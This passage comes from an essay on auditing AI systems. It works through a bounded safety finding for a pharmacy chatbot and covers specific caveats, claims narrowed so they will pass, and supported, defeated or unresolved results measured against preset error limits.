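| Tested repairs | After each repair, inspect the output and add a test that would catch the old fault |

The check for enough change shows that a meaningless figure can easily look impressive. One model seemed about 85 times more sensitive to changes of substance than to changes of format or wording, partly because the ratio's denominator was only 0.012.

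None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six checks, and none could have, because the researchers had not fully implemented the last two. They also studied only two small models, so their work can't show how common these faults are in other audits. The checks are still useful because they give an auditor specific reasons to withhold a conclusion.

Li and colleagues also want auditors to publish a log of every fault they found, with the wrong number and the corrected one. This seems worthwhile, but an auditor who publishes a log will look worse than one who never checked for faults, so a regulator would probably have to require logs from every auditor.

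### From "the model is safe" to a usable finding

Suppose an auditor has tested a pharmacy's chatbot. Before testing, the pharmacy set a limit: the auditor must be able to rule out, with 95% confidence, that more than 1% of answers are dangerous. "The model is safe" would go far beyond the evidence. A bounded finding could use this wording:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The chatbot met the pharmacy's 1% limit for the version and uses described below. |
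| Version | Version 4.2, with the instructions and medicines database in use on 1 October 2026. |
| Uses | Adults' questions in English about medicines sold without a prescription. These made up 60% of all questions in September. |
| Access | The auditor used the public app and read the chatbot's instructions, but did not see the training data or the pharmacy's own tests. The pharmacy stated in writing that it had commissioned no other audit. |
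| Tests | The auditor drew 300 questions at random from September's records, one per customer, and put them to version 4.2. Two pharmacists graded every answer and found none dangerous. The upper bound is just under 1%. |
| Omissions | The auditor did not test long conversations, questions about children or deliberate attempts to mislead the chatbot. |
| Judgement calls | The pharmacists first disagreed about four answers. A third pharmacist judged all four harmless. |
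| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or any change to the model, instructions or database, if sooner. |
| What would change the conclusion | One dangerous answer among the 300, or evidence that the pharmacy's records left out some customers. |

Several of these parts come from a record that Reynolds proposes for each claim. The parts let a reader see how fragile the conclusion is. If the third pharmacist had judged even one of the four disputed answers dangerous, the upper bound would have risen to about 1.6% and the chatbot would not have met the limit. A reader can also work out that a rate just under 1% would allow nearly 1,000 dangerous answers in 100,000 questions, and decide whether the limit was strict enough.

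Stated limits can also affect decisions. For example, a judge excluded a DNA result because it may have fallen outside the range the laboratory had validated. The pharmacy could likewise stop its chatbot from answering questions about children until someone has tested how it answers them.

### Caveats that protect the auditor

A reasonable objection is that auditors will fill their reports with standard caveats that protect them from blame but that nobody reads. IAASB staff (2025) worried that their sample reports for sustainability audits would encourage boilerplate, so for limited assurance they outlined the summary of the auditor's work without supplying full wording.

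A caveat should be specific and should affect the auditor's opinion. "The auditor did not test questions about children" would make no sense in most other reports, so it is hard to copy from one report to another without thinking. If children often use the audited chatbot, the auditor should test those questions or give a qualified opinion. Accounting standard-setters have moved in this direction. ICAP, Pakistan's institute of chartered accountants, explains that under the revised standard on fraud, the inherent limitations of an audit do not reduce the auditor's duty to gather evidence. XRB, New Zealand's standard-setter, notes that missing evidence may lead to more modified conclusions in sustainability audits.

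This reply only partly succeeds. The auditor still decides whether an omission is serious enough to change the opinion, and the audited company often pays the auditor. The auditor also can't list dangers she hasn't thought of.

### Claims chosen because they will pass

A company could also define the claim so narrowly that its system is bound to meet it. If the chatbot does badly on questions about drug interactions, the pharmacy can leave them out of the claim. Reynolds concedes that an evaluator can narrow a failing claim in this way, and suggests settling the claim before testing and having independent people examine it.

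Under financial auditing rules, an auditor who gives an adverse opinion or disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't add a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. An AI auditor who disclaims an opinion on a chatbot as a whole could similarly refuse to call it "safe for adults" in that report.

The rule still allows a company to commission an audit of only one part. If the audit reports what share of real use it covers, as the pharmacy's finding does, readers can see when the scope is narrow, but they can't tell whether the other 40% contains the most dangerous questions. A buyer or regulator who is worried about that has to choose the scope themselves.

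### Readers who need a yes or a no

Even a heavily qualified audit finding can help a hospital decide whether to buy a diagnostic tool, if the hospital sets its limit in advance. Reynolds sorts results into supported, defeated and unresolved. In the hypothetical law firm, the limit is a 3% rate of defective memos after review, and each test covers 200 memos. One defective memo gives an upper bound of 2.35%, which supports the claim that the rate is within the limit. Two give an upper bound of 3.11%, which leaves the claim unresolved. Eighteen give a lower bound of 5.9%, which defeats it. The firm can decide beforehand to treat an unresolved result as a no.

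A website can then show a single word such as "supported", as long as the word links to the full finding. The IAASB has a similar rule on symbols.

The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, since one more defect can change the conclusion from yes to no. Many readers can't set their own limit. A pharmacy customer with a question about painkillers won't read a long finding or work out an acceptable error rate, so a regulator or the pharmacy has to choose one for her. More testing would measure the error rate more precisely, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.
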